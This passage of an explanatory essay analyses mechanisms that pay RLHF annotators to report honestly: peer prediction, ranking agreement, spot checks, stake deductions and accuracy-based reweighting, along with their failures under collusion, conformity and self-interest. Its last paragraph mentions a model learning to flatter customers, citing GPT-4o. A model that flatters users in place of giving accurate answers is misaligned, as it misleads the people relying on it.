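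Take three outputs, A, B and C, whose ranking is random but which everyone perceives without error. An annotator who compares A with B sees that A is better, which leaves three possible rankings:

| True ranking | C against B | C against A | Pay for clicking A | Pay for clicking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B wins | A wins | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | C wins | A wins | 2 | −2 |
| C, A, B | C wins | C wins | 0 | 0 |

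If the annotator clicks A, the answer matches the first peer's with probability 2/3 and the second's with probability 1/3. The annotator therefore earns 2(2/3 − 1/3) = 2/3 on average by answering honestly and loses 2/3 on average by lying. If the peers click at random, or always choose the first output of their pair, the average payment is zero whatever the annotator does.

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that the scheme has a truthful equilibrium, and that annotators earn no more in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy. They earn as much in only one of these, where everyone reverses every answer. Without extra information, no scheme can pay annotators less when they all reverse their answers than when they all answer honestly. Each annotator needs to judge only one pair.

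The theorem assumes that annotators care only about their pay and that, before they look, no output is more likely than another to be the better one. It also assumes that their clicks are independent, noisy readings of one shared ranking, and that the noise satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition. The company must also collect enough comparisons to find a suitable third output for every pair, which at worst multiplies the number of comparisons by six.

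Noise makes the incentive much weaker. If every annotator clicks in line with the shared ranking only 80% of the time, honesty earns 0.24 on average instead of 0.67. To cover $0.50 worth of effort, the company would have to pay about $2.08 per point, so a single click could cost an annotator $4.17. A company that can't fine people could add $4.17 to every payment, but honest annotators would then earn $4.67 on average for work that costs them $0.50. (Chen, Feng and Yu suggest adding one point to rule out negative payments, but the lowest payment is −2, so it takes two.)

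### What sushi eaters and music fans would have earned

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers at random 100 times and averaged the resulting payments. Their main group was 249 women of similar ages and backgrounds. Of these, 76% had a positive average, compared with about half when the researchers replaced all the answers with random ones. The mean payment was 0.137. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5% had a positive average and the mean was 0.138, so the result doesn't depend on choosing similar people.

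A mean of 0.14 is only about a fifth of what a perfectly shared ranking would produce, which is unsurprising for a matter of taste. More than a fifth of people would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest. Some of them were unlucky, since an average over 100 draws is still noisy. Even if everyone had the same expected payment, about 17% would have ended up at or below zero. So the number of people whose tastes would reliably have cost them money is probably much smaller than a fifth.

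The test with Last.fm, a music website, used a different version of the scheme, which rewards people for matching a friend and penalizes them for matching a stranger, on the theory that friends have similar tastes. The question was whether each of 1,892 users listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% listened to, honest reports earned 0.37 on average and 76% of users had a net gain. For the Beatles, the figures were 0.14 and 68.5%, and the scheme did worse for less popular artists.

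In both tests, the researchers calculated payments from data that people had supplied for other reasons. The results support the claim that honest answers would earn more than random ones, but they provide no evidence of how people behave when their pay depends on the scheme.

### Paying for agreement on whole rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying for agreement, this time on rankings. An annotator ranks $M$ outputs and earns a point for every pair that a peer puts in the same order, and loses a point for every pair the peer puts in the opposite order. Summed over all peers, the score is

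$$U_n=\sum_{n'\neq n}\left[\binom{M}{2}-2\,d(r_n,r_{n'})\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. With four outputs there are six pairs, so an annotator who disagrees with a peer on one pair gets 5 − 1 = 4 points from that peer.

Paying for matches failed with the safety labels because "safe" was more likely to match a peer's label even before anyone read the answer. When annotators compare two outputs in random order, each output is equally likely beforehand to be the one a peer prefers. An annotator's own preference then makes it more likely that a peer has the same preference, so reporting it honestly gives the best chance of a match. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove this for a class of models that includes the Bradley–Terry model's extension to rankings.

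They also guarantee more than a higher average score for honesty. If the peers are honest, an honest annotator is at least as likely as a liar to reach any given score. This matters to an annotator who cares only about reaching the score needed for the next contract, and who might accept a lower average for a better chance of passing. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) introduced this standard in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* and found that no existing scheme met it without strong assumptions. Turning scores into lottery tickets meets the standard but often makes pay less sensitive to the quality of the work.

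The newer scheme allows some annotators to be more accurate than others, and it accepts coarser reports, such as an annotator's top three outputs or a sorting into good, borderline and bad. Annotators may also rank different subsets of the outputs, but then the company has to score each annotator against a single randomly chosen peer. If it added up the scores from comparisons with several peers, an honest annotator could be more likely than a liar to get the lowest possible payment.

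In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest answers scored higher than dishonest ones at every level, as the theory predicts. On the sushi data, they did so at most but not all levels. A person's average score also fell steadily as the researchers scrambled that person's ranking more, so the score reflects quality. The drawback is that at least two annotators have to judge every pair, whereas the bonus-penalty payment works with one annotator per pair.

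Neither scheme models effort in any detail. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat effort and honesty as two parts of an annotator's strategy and name three properties that a payment scheme for RLHF should have:

- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility
- ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility
- Effort Competitiveness

The second property is a form of truthful equilibrium, and the third presumably requires careful work to pay at least as well as careless work. The first is very demanding if it means that answering without looking at the task must never be an equilibrium, since Gao and colleagues regard such equilibria as unavoidable when pay depends only on comparing reports. Manyika and colleagues propose the Acyclic Peer Agreement framework, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties.

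### An honest minority

All these guarantees assume that annotators are trying to perceive the same ranking. Suppose instead that they disagree about three answers on rent caps, one in favour (A), one neutral (B) and one against (C). Four in five annotators rank them A, B, C, and the rest rank them C, B, A. This is realistic, since the average split on language model responses in Wojtowicz and colleagues' data was also 80–20.

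Under the bonus-penalty payment, an annotator from the minority compares C with A, and their honest answer is C. The first peer compares B with A and chooses B 20% of the time. The second peer compares B with C and chooses B 80% of the time.

| The minority annotator's click | Chance of matching first peer | Chance of matching second peer | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (honest) | 20% | 80% | −1.2 |
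| A (conformist) | 80% | 20% | +1.2 |

On the other two pairs, the annotator earns zero on average whether they answer honestly or conform. Across all three pairs, an honest annotator therefore loses 0.4 per click, and one who conforms earns 0.4. Under the newer scheme, an annotator loses 1.8 points per peer by reporting their honest ranking and gains 1.8 by reporting the majority's. That scheme allows annotators to differ in accuracy, but not in what they want.

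If the minority conforms, the company has paid annotators to hide their disagreement, and it records unanimous support for A over C. The Bradley–Terry lead of A over C then grows without limit, whereas honest clicks would have put it at about 1.4.

Annotators can only conform if they know they are in the minority. Someone who has no idea what others think can reasonably take their own reaction as a clue to others' views, and the theorem assumes that everyone does this. But most people have some idea of what others think about rent caps.

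Chen, Feng and Yu consider a shared ranking reasonable for the quality of language model outputs but acknowledge that it is not for polarized political questions. They give the example of an early adopter of new phones whose pay depends on the answers of two late adopters. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that annotators differ intrinsically in preference data in general and that this rules out methods that assume one true label.

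One remedy is to compare annotators only with people like themselves. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes later work that sorts a mixed population into clusters to reduce the data needed to estimate how people's answers are related. A company could try using similar clusters to choose each annotator's peers. If it scored the minority annotator only against others who oppose rent caps, honest answers would again earn more than dishonest ones. But the company has to infer the clusters from earlier reports, and annotators could imitate whichever cluster is easiest to match. Choosing annotators' friends as their peers isn't reliable either. In the Last.fm version, a Lady Gaga listener none of whose friends listen to her would lose 0.64 on average by admitting to listening.

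In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, scoring each model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third one's answer. In their theory, honesty is close to an equilibrium even when participants hold different beliefs about how others will answer, provided there are many participants and their beliefs come from one common distribution. With two possible answers and moderate variation in beliefs, their formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many predictors to limit the gain from lying to 0.1.

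This helps when a lie would have to be tailored to particular peers, because a large pool makes that pointless. It helps less with the opponent of rent caps, who knows what most of the pool thinks. The limit also applies only to the average gain from lying before participants know their own answers, so people with rare views might gain much more than 0.1.

For now, it is safer to use peer prediction only for questions on which annotators should agree, such as whether a summary is accurate. Coyne reached the same conclusion about agreement checks for different reasons.

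### Collusion and cheap signals

Annotators who agree on a question can still coordinate on something easier to observe, such as length. If everyone clicks on the shorter answer, they follow a shared ranking that they can read without error and almost without effort. Under the bonus-penalty payment, they earn 2/3 per click, compared with 0.24 for honest annotators who are 80% accurate. If three annotators judge the three pairs among three outputs and the company scores them against one another, 2/3 is also the most they can average.

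They don't have to meet to arrange this. Copying the verdicts of the same AI tool would have the same effect.

Chen, Feng and Yu's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that annotators observe only which output is better. Gao and colleagues show that the problem affects any scheme that pays on the basis of reports alone and doesn't require knowledge of how annotators' observations are distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish a report about quality from a report about length. If both kinds of observation can support an equilibrium, the useless one may pay more. When observing quality takes effort and the useless observation takes none, there are always situations in which every annotator prefers the useless equilibrium.

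*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes randomly shuffling and rephrasing the outputs for each annotator. This prevents some coordination, such as agreeing to rank "Response 1" first. But the paper acknowledges that its scheme works less well when annotators can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to check. Length is one such signal, since a long answer usually remains long after rephrasing.

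### Whether spot checks do better

Gao and colleagues argue that a company with access to trusted evaluators should drop peer prediction. They say it should check a random share of reports against a trusted evaluator's judgment, pay annotators for agreement on those reports, and pay a fixed amount for the rest.

Suppose careful work costs an annotator $0.50 per task and the company pays $10 for matching a trusted evaluator on a checked task. A careful annotator matches 80% of the time, and one who just clicks on the shorter answer matches 50% of the time. Careful work earns $3 more per checked task, so the company has to check 0.50/3, or about 17%, of tasks to make up for its cost. Honesty is the best choice whatever the other annotators do.

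Suppose the company also pays $1 for matching a peer on each unchecked task. If everyone clicks on the shorter answer, they always match, while careful annotators match only 68% of the time. The company now has to check at least 25% of tasks before annotators earn more if they all work honestly than if they all click on the shorter answer. Adding peer prediction makes the checks less effective because they must also outweigh the reward for coordinating.

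Gao and colleagues prove that this holds for every scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing how annotators' observations are distributed. The simple method needs no more checks than the combined one and gives a stronger guarantee. They also report that a peer-grading system of this simple kind worked well in a large university class over three years.

The comparison does not entirely rule out peer prediction. Gao and colleagues count only the number of checks and treat rewards as free, which suits grades or points better than wages. They also assume that trusted evaluators judge true quality without bias. No such evaluator exists for questions like rent caps, where an expert's disagreement with an annotator reveals very little about whether the annotator was careful. Peer prediction also fails on these questions, but for a different reason.

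A company can also arrange annotators in layers so that checking a few of them gives the rest a reason to be honest. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, trusted evaluators check only the top layer, and everyone else's pay depends on agreement with the layer above. If the top layer has a strong enough reason to be honest, so does the next, and so on down, and honesty is the only equilibrium. All participants have to know which layer they are in.

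The evidence is mixed on whether annotators would settle on a useless equilibrium. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that participants who adjust their strategies by certain learning rules end up reporting honestly under a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. The proof covers tasks with two possible answers, and real annotators may not learn that way.

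AI tools weaken spot checks too. If a tool matches the trusted evaluator 79% of the time and a careful annotator 80%, the company in the example would have to raise its payment per match from $10 to $300 to make careful work worthwhile. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe this as a general failure of pay based on accuracy, in which the payments needed to sustain human effort grow without limit as AI improves. They propose an auditing scheme that sustains a chosen level of effort at finite cost. A developer who only wants correct answers might use the tool instead, but one who wants to know what people think still needs annotators to do the reading themselves.

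## When annotators care about the model more than their pay

Peer prediction and spot checks suit annotators who care only about money. Suppose an annotator works for a company that makes accounting software, and the developer asks them which of two chatbot answers gives better advice on choosing such software. One answer is balanced and the other recommends the company's product. The annotator thinks the balanced answer is better. Lying might cost them some pay, but it might bring customers to the company.

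A strategyproof aggregation rule doesn't solve this problem, because the developer asked which answer is better, not which one the annotator wants.

### The condition for honesty

Let $P(r)$ be an annotator's expected pay after giving report $r$, and let $V(r)$ be what the resulting model is worth to them in dollars. They choose the report with the highest $P(r)+V(r)$, so the honest report $h$ is their best choice only if, for every lie $\ell$,

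$$P(h)-P(\ell)\ \ge\ V(\ell)-V(h)$$

The left side is the pay an annotator loses by lying, and the right side is what they gain from the changed model. Under a flat wage the left side is zero, so the annotator gains from any lie that changes the model in their favor. The left side is also zero under gold questions, however large the bonus, if the annotator lies only on disputed subjects.

The bonus-penalty payment from peer prediction lowers an annotator's average pay for each false click. If annotators share a ranking perfectly, a false click turns an average gain of 2/3 of a unit into a loss of 2/3, a drop of 4/3 units. If the click is worth $g$ dollars to the annotator through its effect on the model, a unit must be worth at least $3g/4$ dollars to deter it. If annotators follow the shared ranking only 80% of the time, the drop is 0.48 units, and a unit must be worth at least $2.08g$ dollars.

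This works only if the peers are honest. If they all work for the same software company, an annotator may earn more by lying along with them. Larger payments also give honest dissenters more reason to conform. The opponent of rent caps in the earlier example could earn 2.4 units more on one comparison by siding with the majority. At $3g/4$ dollars per unit, that is $1.8g$ dollars, so this annotator will conform if an honest click is worth $g$ dollars to them.

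Externality charges need no extra bonus, because they already subtract everyone else's loss from the annotator's gain. But the developer has to collect them. It can collect a charge through a hospital's bill, but an anonymous user who owes $10,000 can abandon the account.

### What the bonus would cost

Let $B$ be what a complete change in the model's behaviour is worth to an annotator, and let $w$ be the share of that change one annotator's reports can cause. The annotator gains $wB$ by lying. If the developer can't fine anyone, a liar's pay can't fall below zero, so the pay for honest reports must be at least $wB$ even if the developer catches every lie. A developer that doesn't know which of its $K$ annotators has this stake in the model must offer that pay to all of them, at a total cost of at least $KwB$.

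If the developer averages everyone's judgments, $w$ is $1/K$ and the total is $B$, however many annotators there are. Hiring more people makes each bonus smaller but doesn't reduce the bill. Under a majority vote with the other annotators evenly split, one vote decides the result with a probability of about $0.8/\sqrt K$, so the bill grows as the developer hires more people. For a stake of $10 million:

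| Annotators | Averaging, each | Averaging, total | Close vote, each | Close vote, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $10 million | $800,000 | $80 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million | $80,000 | $800 million |

All these figures double if the stake doubles, and they fall to almost nothing when the vote isn't close. For example, if 60% of 10,000 annotators reliably vote for the better answer, a single vote almost never matters.

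An hourly worker usually has far less to gain from lying. The worker in the earlier example would lose $5,000 if the vendor dismissed them. Suppose they would pay $200 to make a chatbot favour rent caps, and their answers have a weight of 1/1,000. Lying is then worth 20 cents to them, and an extra 1-in-25,000 chance of dismissal is enough to deter them. If they are the only annotator who sees questions about rent caps, lying is worth the full $200, and the extra chance of dismissal has to be 4% to deter them.

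But if a recommendation is worth $10 million to the software company, a weight of 1/1,000 is worth $10,000, so even certain dismissal from a $5,000 job wouldn't deter it. The company could also pay the hourly worker $6,000 to lie. A developer therefore can't judge an annotator's stake only by the annotator's own opinions.

### Subtracting the stake from the pay

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which experts forecast an event and care what the listener does with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster how likely it is to rain on the day of a ceremony. If rain is likely enough, the mayor will move the ceremony from the park to a private hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

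Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is 40% or more, and the booking is worth $100 to the forecaster. The mayor pays by a quadratic score,

$$s(r,x)=200\left[1-(r-x)^2\right]$$

where $r$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster with no stake maximizes the expected score by reporting their true belief. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only $2 of expected score by reporting 40%, and gains $100 from the booking.

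Boutilier's solution is to subtract the forecaster's stake in the decision from the score. If $d(r)$ is the decision that follows from forecast $r$, and $b$ is its value to the forecaster, then

$$\text{pay}=s(r,x)-b(d(r)),\qquad \text{pay}+\text{stake}=s(r,x)$$

The stake cancels out, and the forecaster is left with an ordinary proper score:

| Forecast | Expected score | Value of the decision | Total without the deduction | Total with it |
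|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | $158 | $0 | $158 | $158 |
| 40% | $156 | $100 | $256 | $156 |

Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The forecaster maximizes pay plus stake, so this total must be a proper score, which means the pay must be a proper score minus the stake. The mayor doesn't need to reveal the 40% threshold in advance, only to announce the score and promise to deduct the forecaster's stake in whichever decision follows.

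The forecaster might still refuse to take part, hoping that the mayor will book the hall anyway. The cheapest rule that prevents this pays the forecaster $100 if the mayor chooses the park and nothing if she books the hall. The forecaster then gets $100 either way, and so has no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either. The equivalent for the software company would be a payment of $10 million whenever the developer decided not to recommend its product. Boutilier therefore advises using experts who have little at stake in the decision, whose interests match the decision maker's, or whom the decision maker can compel to take part.

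The mayor also has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows the value of each decision only to within a range of δ dollars, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if she takes every estimate from the same point in its range, such as the middle.

Even a small error can matter if the score is weak. If the booking is worth $120 and the mayor deducts only $100, the remaining $20 is enough to make the forecaster report 40% whenever they believe the chance is above about 8%. If the mayor multiplies the score by 100, only forecasters within about three percentage points of the threshold will lie. Such lies do little harm, since near the threshold the mayor hardly minds which place she picks. To save money, Boutilier suggests penalizing errors heavily only near the threshold.

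This reassurance is weaker for a language model, which usually shifts gradually instead of switching at a threshold. Suppose an annotator reports a probability, and raising it from 0 to 1 would be worth $g$ dollars more to them than the developer deducts. If the score is quadratic with a scale of $s$ dollars, their best report is their true belief plus

$$\frac{g}{2s}$$

If $g$ is $20 and $s$ is $200, they exaggerate by five percentage points. A larger scale reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, because the penalty for a small lie is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain is proportional to the size itself. Boutilier suggests that a decision maker could restore full honesty by randomizing decisions near the threshold, but an ordinary smooth score would have the same problem. Clicks avoid this problem because the smallest possible lie is a whole click.

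The problem is more expensive to solve with several experts. In a common kind of prediction market, each newcomer pays for the forecast they replace, so the sponsor pays only for the last one. Boutilier finds that when experts have stakes, the sponsor generally has to subsidize the market in proportion to their number. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied the related danger that experts can change the outcome after forecasting it. They found that with $n$ experts, removing the incentive to do so can cost on the order of $n$ times as much as a mechanism without that protection.

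### Known and hidden stakes

A listener who knows about an expert's stake can sometimes learn the truth without paying to remove that stake. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, imagine that a US health agency uses a prediction market to decide how much flu vaccine to buy. One of the traders makes the vaccine and profits if the market's final probability of a bad flu season is high.

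In their model, the vaccine maker trades first, and a second trader with other evidence trades last. Each earns the amount by which their trade improves a logarithmic score. Suppose the score is $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happens, and the maker's evidence points to either a 30% or a 60% chance of a bad season. A maker who believes 30% but reports 60% earns $184 less in the market, on average, than by reporting honestly. If convincing the second trader is worth $300 in vaccine sales, the maker gains $116 on average by lying.

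The second trader, knowing this, won't believe a report of 60%. But a maker who believes 60% can report 68%. A maker who believed 30% would lose slightly more than $300 by reporting that much, so the second trader can conclude that the evidence is strong. The exaggeration costs the maker who believes 60% only about $14, and the final market price uses both traders' evidence. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever a maker with strong evidence is willing to report a probability at least as high as the point where a maker with weak evidence would stop exaggerating. Other equilibria, in which the second trader learns less, may also exist.

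This no longer works if the second trader only suspects that the vaccine maker has a stake. A maker with weak evidence can report 60%, just as a trader with strong evidence and no stake would. Chen, Gao and colleagues show that in this case, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence if the stake is large enough.

A developer therefore has good reason to ask annotators to disclose their interests, even if it can't pay them enough to ignore those interests. But it can't just average the reports of annotators with known interests, because in the equilibrium above they report 68% when their actual estimate is 60%.

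### Future influence as a reward

Developers can also reward accurate annotators with more influence over later training. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who give feedback over many rounds and want as much weight as possible in the developer's average.

In each round, annotator $i$ reports a probability $r_i$ that the first of two outputs is better. The developer trains the model on the weighted average of the reports, and later learns the correct answer $x$, which is 1 or 0. It then updates the annotator's weight:

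$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\left[1-\alpha(r_i-x)^2\right]$$

With several tasks in a round, it uses the average squared error. The step size α determines how quickly inaccurate annotators lose weight.

To an annotator who believes that $x$ is 1 with probability $p$, the expected multiplier is

$$1-\alpha\left[(r_i-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]$$

Only the first term in the bracket depends on the report, and it is zero when $r_i=p$. With α at 0.1, an annotator who is 70% sure keeps 97.9% of their weight on average by reporting 0.7 and 97.0% by claiming to be certain. A lower weight now also means a lower weight in every later round, so honesty maximizes the total as well. (This step needs an assumption that today's answer doesn't tell the annotator how difficult later tasks will be.)

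Hao and Duan judge an aggregation rule by its regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the single most accurate annotator. Suppose one of five annotators is always certain and right, while the other four always report 0.5. Whichever answer is correct, a plain average is off by 0.4 and the median by 0.5. Neither rule takes annotators' past accuracy into account, so both repeat these errors in every round and their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

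Under the reweighting rule with $N$ annotators, regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\alpha}+\frac{9\alpha T}{8}$$

The first term reflects the time it takes to find the best annotator, and the second the cost of reacting too strongly to single results. The best compromise is $\alpha=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which makes the limit $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. In the example with five annotators:

| Rounds | Regret, average | Regret, median | Most regret under reweighting |
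|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 25 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 269 |

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With the weekly rounds Hao and Duan suggest, the limit on regret would take more than five years to fall below the plain average's regret in this example. The rule may do much better than its limit in practice, and a developer that can check answers daily wouldn't have to wait as long.

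Hao and Duan also argue that the median isn't truthful for these annotators. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, because Moulin's voters want the result to be close to their ideal, while Hao and Duan's annotators want the developer to use their report. If everyone else reports 0.6, an annotator who believes 0.9 has to report 0.6 to have any chance of being the median.

### Simulated annotators and radio receivers

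The 2024 paper tested the rule on made-up preferences and made-up correct answers. The more accurate simulated annotators gained relative weight, and regret per round fell towards zero, as the theory predicts. The extended version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, simulated five annotators of very different accuracy. After 500 rounds, the best one had over 90% of the weight. When the developer could ask only one annotator per round, the best annotator's weight was still near 80% after 2,500 rounds.

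The extended version also reports fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy. Radio receivers of varying quality served as the annotators. Over 20 rounds, the reweighting rule had the highest win rate of the methods tested. But the win rate counts questions that the trained model gets right and the original gets wrong, without subtracting those where training made the model worse.

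One of the rival methods was Hedge, a standard algorithm that multiplies each annotator's weight by $e^{-\eta(r-x)^2}$. Hedge gives annotators a reason to misreport, but only slightly. With η at 0.1, an annotator who is 70% sure does best by reporting about 71%. Such a small exaggeration can hardly explain why Hedge did so much worse in the tests, so the simulated liars presumably exaggerated more than was in their interest. No experiment tested whether people become more honest when accuracy earns them influence.

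### Earlier work on selfish experts

The honesty result is older than its application to language models. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, consider websites such as FiveThirtyEight, which combined opinion polls and gave more weight to pollsters with better records. They prove that a weight update makes honesty optimal if and only if the update is a proper scoring rule, and they cover the squared-error update that Hao and Duan use. Experts also can't increase their group's total expected weight by colluding, because honesty maximizes it.

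Whether experts do best by reporting honestly depends on the error measure. If the update uses the absolute error $|r-x|$ instead of its square, an expert who believes 49% does best by reporting 0, and one who believes 51% by reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that such rounding can make a standard algorithm's total error four times that of the best expert. They designed an alternative that rewards honest reports and limits this factor to about 3.4, or 2.62 if the algorithm may randomize. But they also prove that, for absolute error, no algorithm in a broad class can make regret per round approach zero when experts are selfish, although this is possible when experts are honest.

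Freeman and colleagues combined honesty with vanishing regret in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), and *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) continues that research. Freeman and colleagues' experts care about their influence on the prediction, which depends on their share of the total weight, whereas Hao and Duan's annotators care only about their own weight. An annotator whose weight stays at 0.5 has 83% of the influence if the only other annotator has a weight of 0.1, but 33% if the other has a weight of 1.

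Competition for a single prize gives people a more obvious reason to misreport. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that when only the best-scoring forecaster wins, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. A developer that gave next year's contract only to the annotator with the highest weight would create the same incentive.

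### When no later truth exists

An annotator with a stake usually wants influence in order to use it. The software company could answer honestly for months, build up a high weight, and then lie about its own product. With 100 annotators and 1,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's step size is 0.064, so a completely false report lowers the annotator's later weight by at most 6.4%. If the round has 50 tasks and the company lies on only one, the reduction is at most 0.13%. A lie in the last round carries no penalty because there is no later weight to lose. Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover this strategy because their annotators value weight for its own sake, whatever the model recommends.

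The rule also needs a correct answer that the developer can learn later. The extended version uses questions such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can confirm. It tolerates some errors in these checks. If the developer records the wrong answer 5% of the time, an annotator who is 90% sure does best by reporting 86%. The rule would also suit code that passes or fails tests and forecasts of events in the near future.

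No later event settles whether a chatbot should favour rent caps, so an annotator who gives a false report on that question loses no weight. The 2024 paper proposes learning the correct answer from customers' experience with the model. On matters of taste, annotators would then do best by predicting what customers will like, and the model could learn to flatter customers, as GPT-4o did. The software company could also pose as a customer and vote for its own product, which would make its earlier false reports look accurate and increase its weight.
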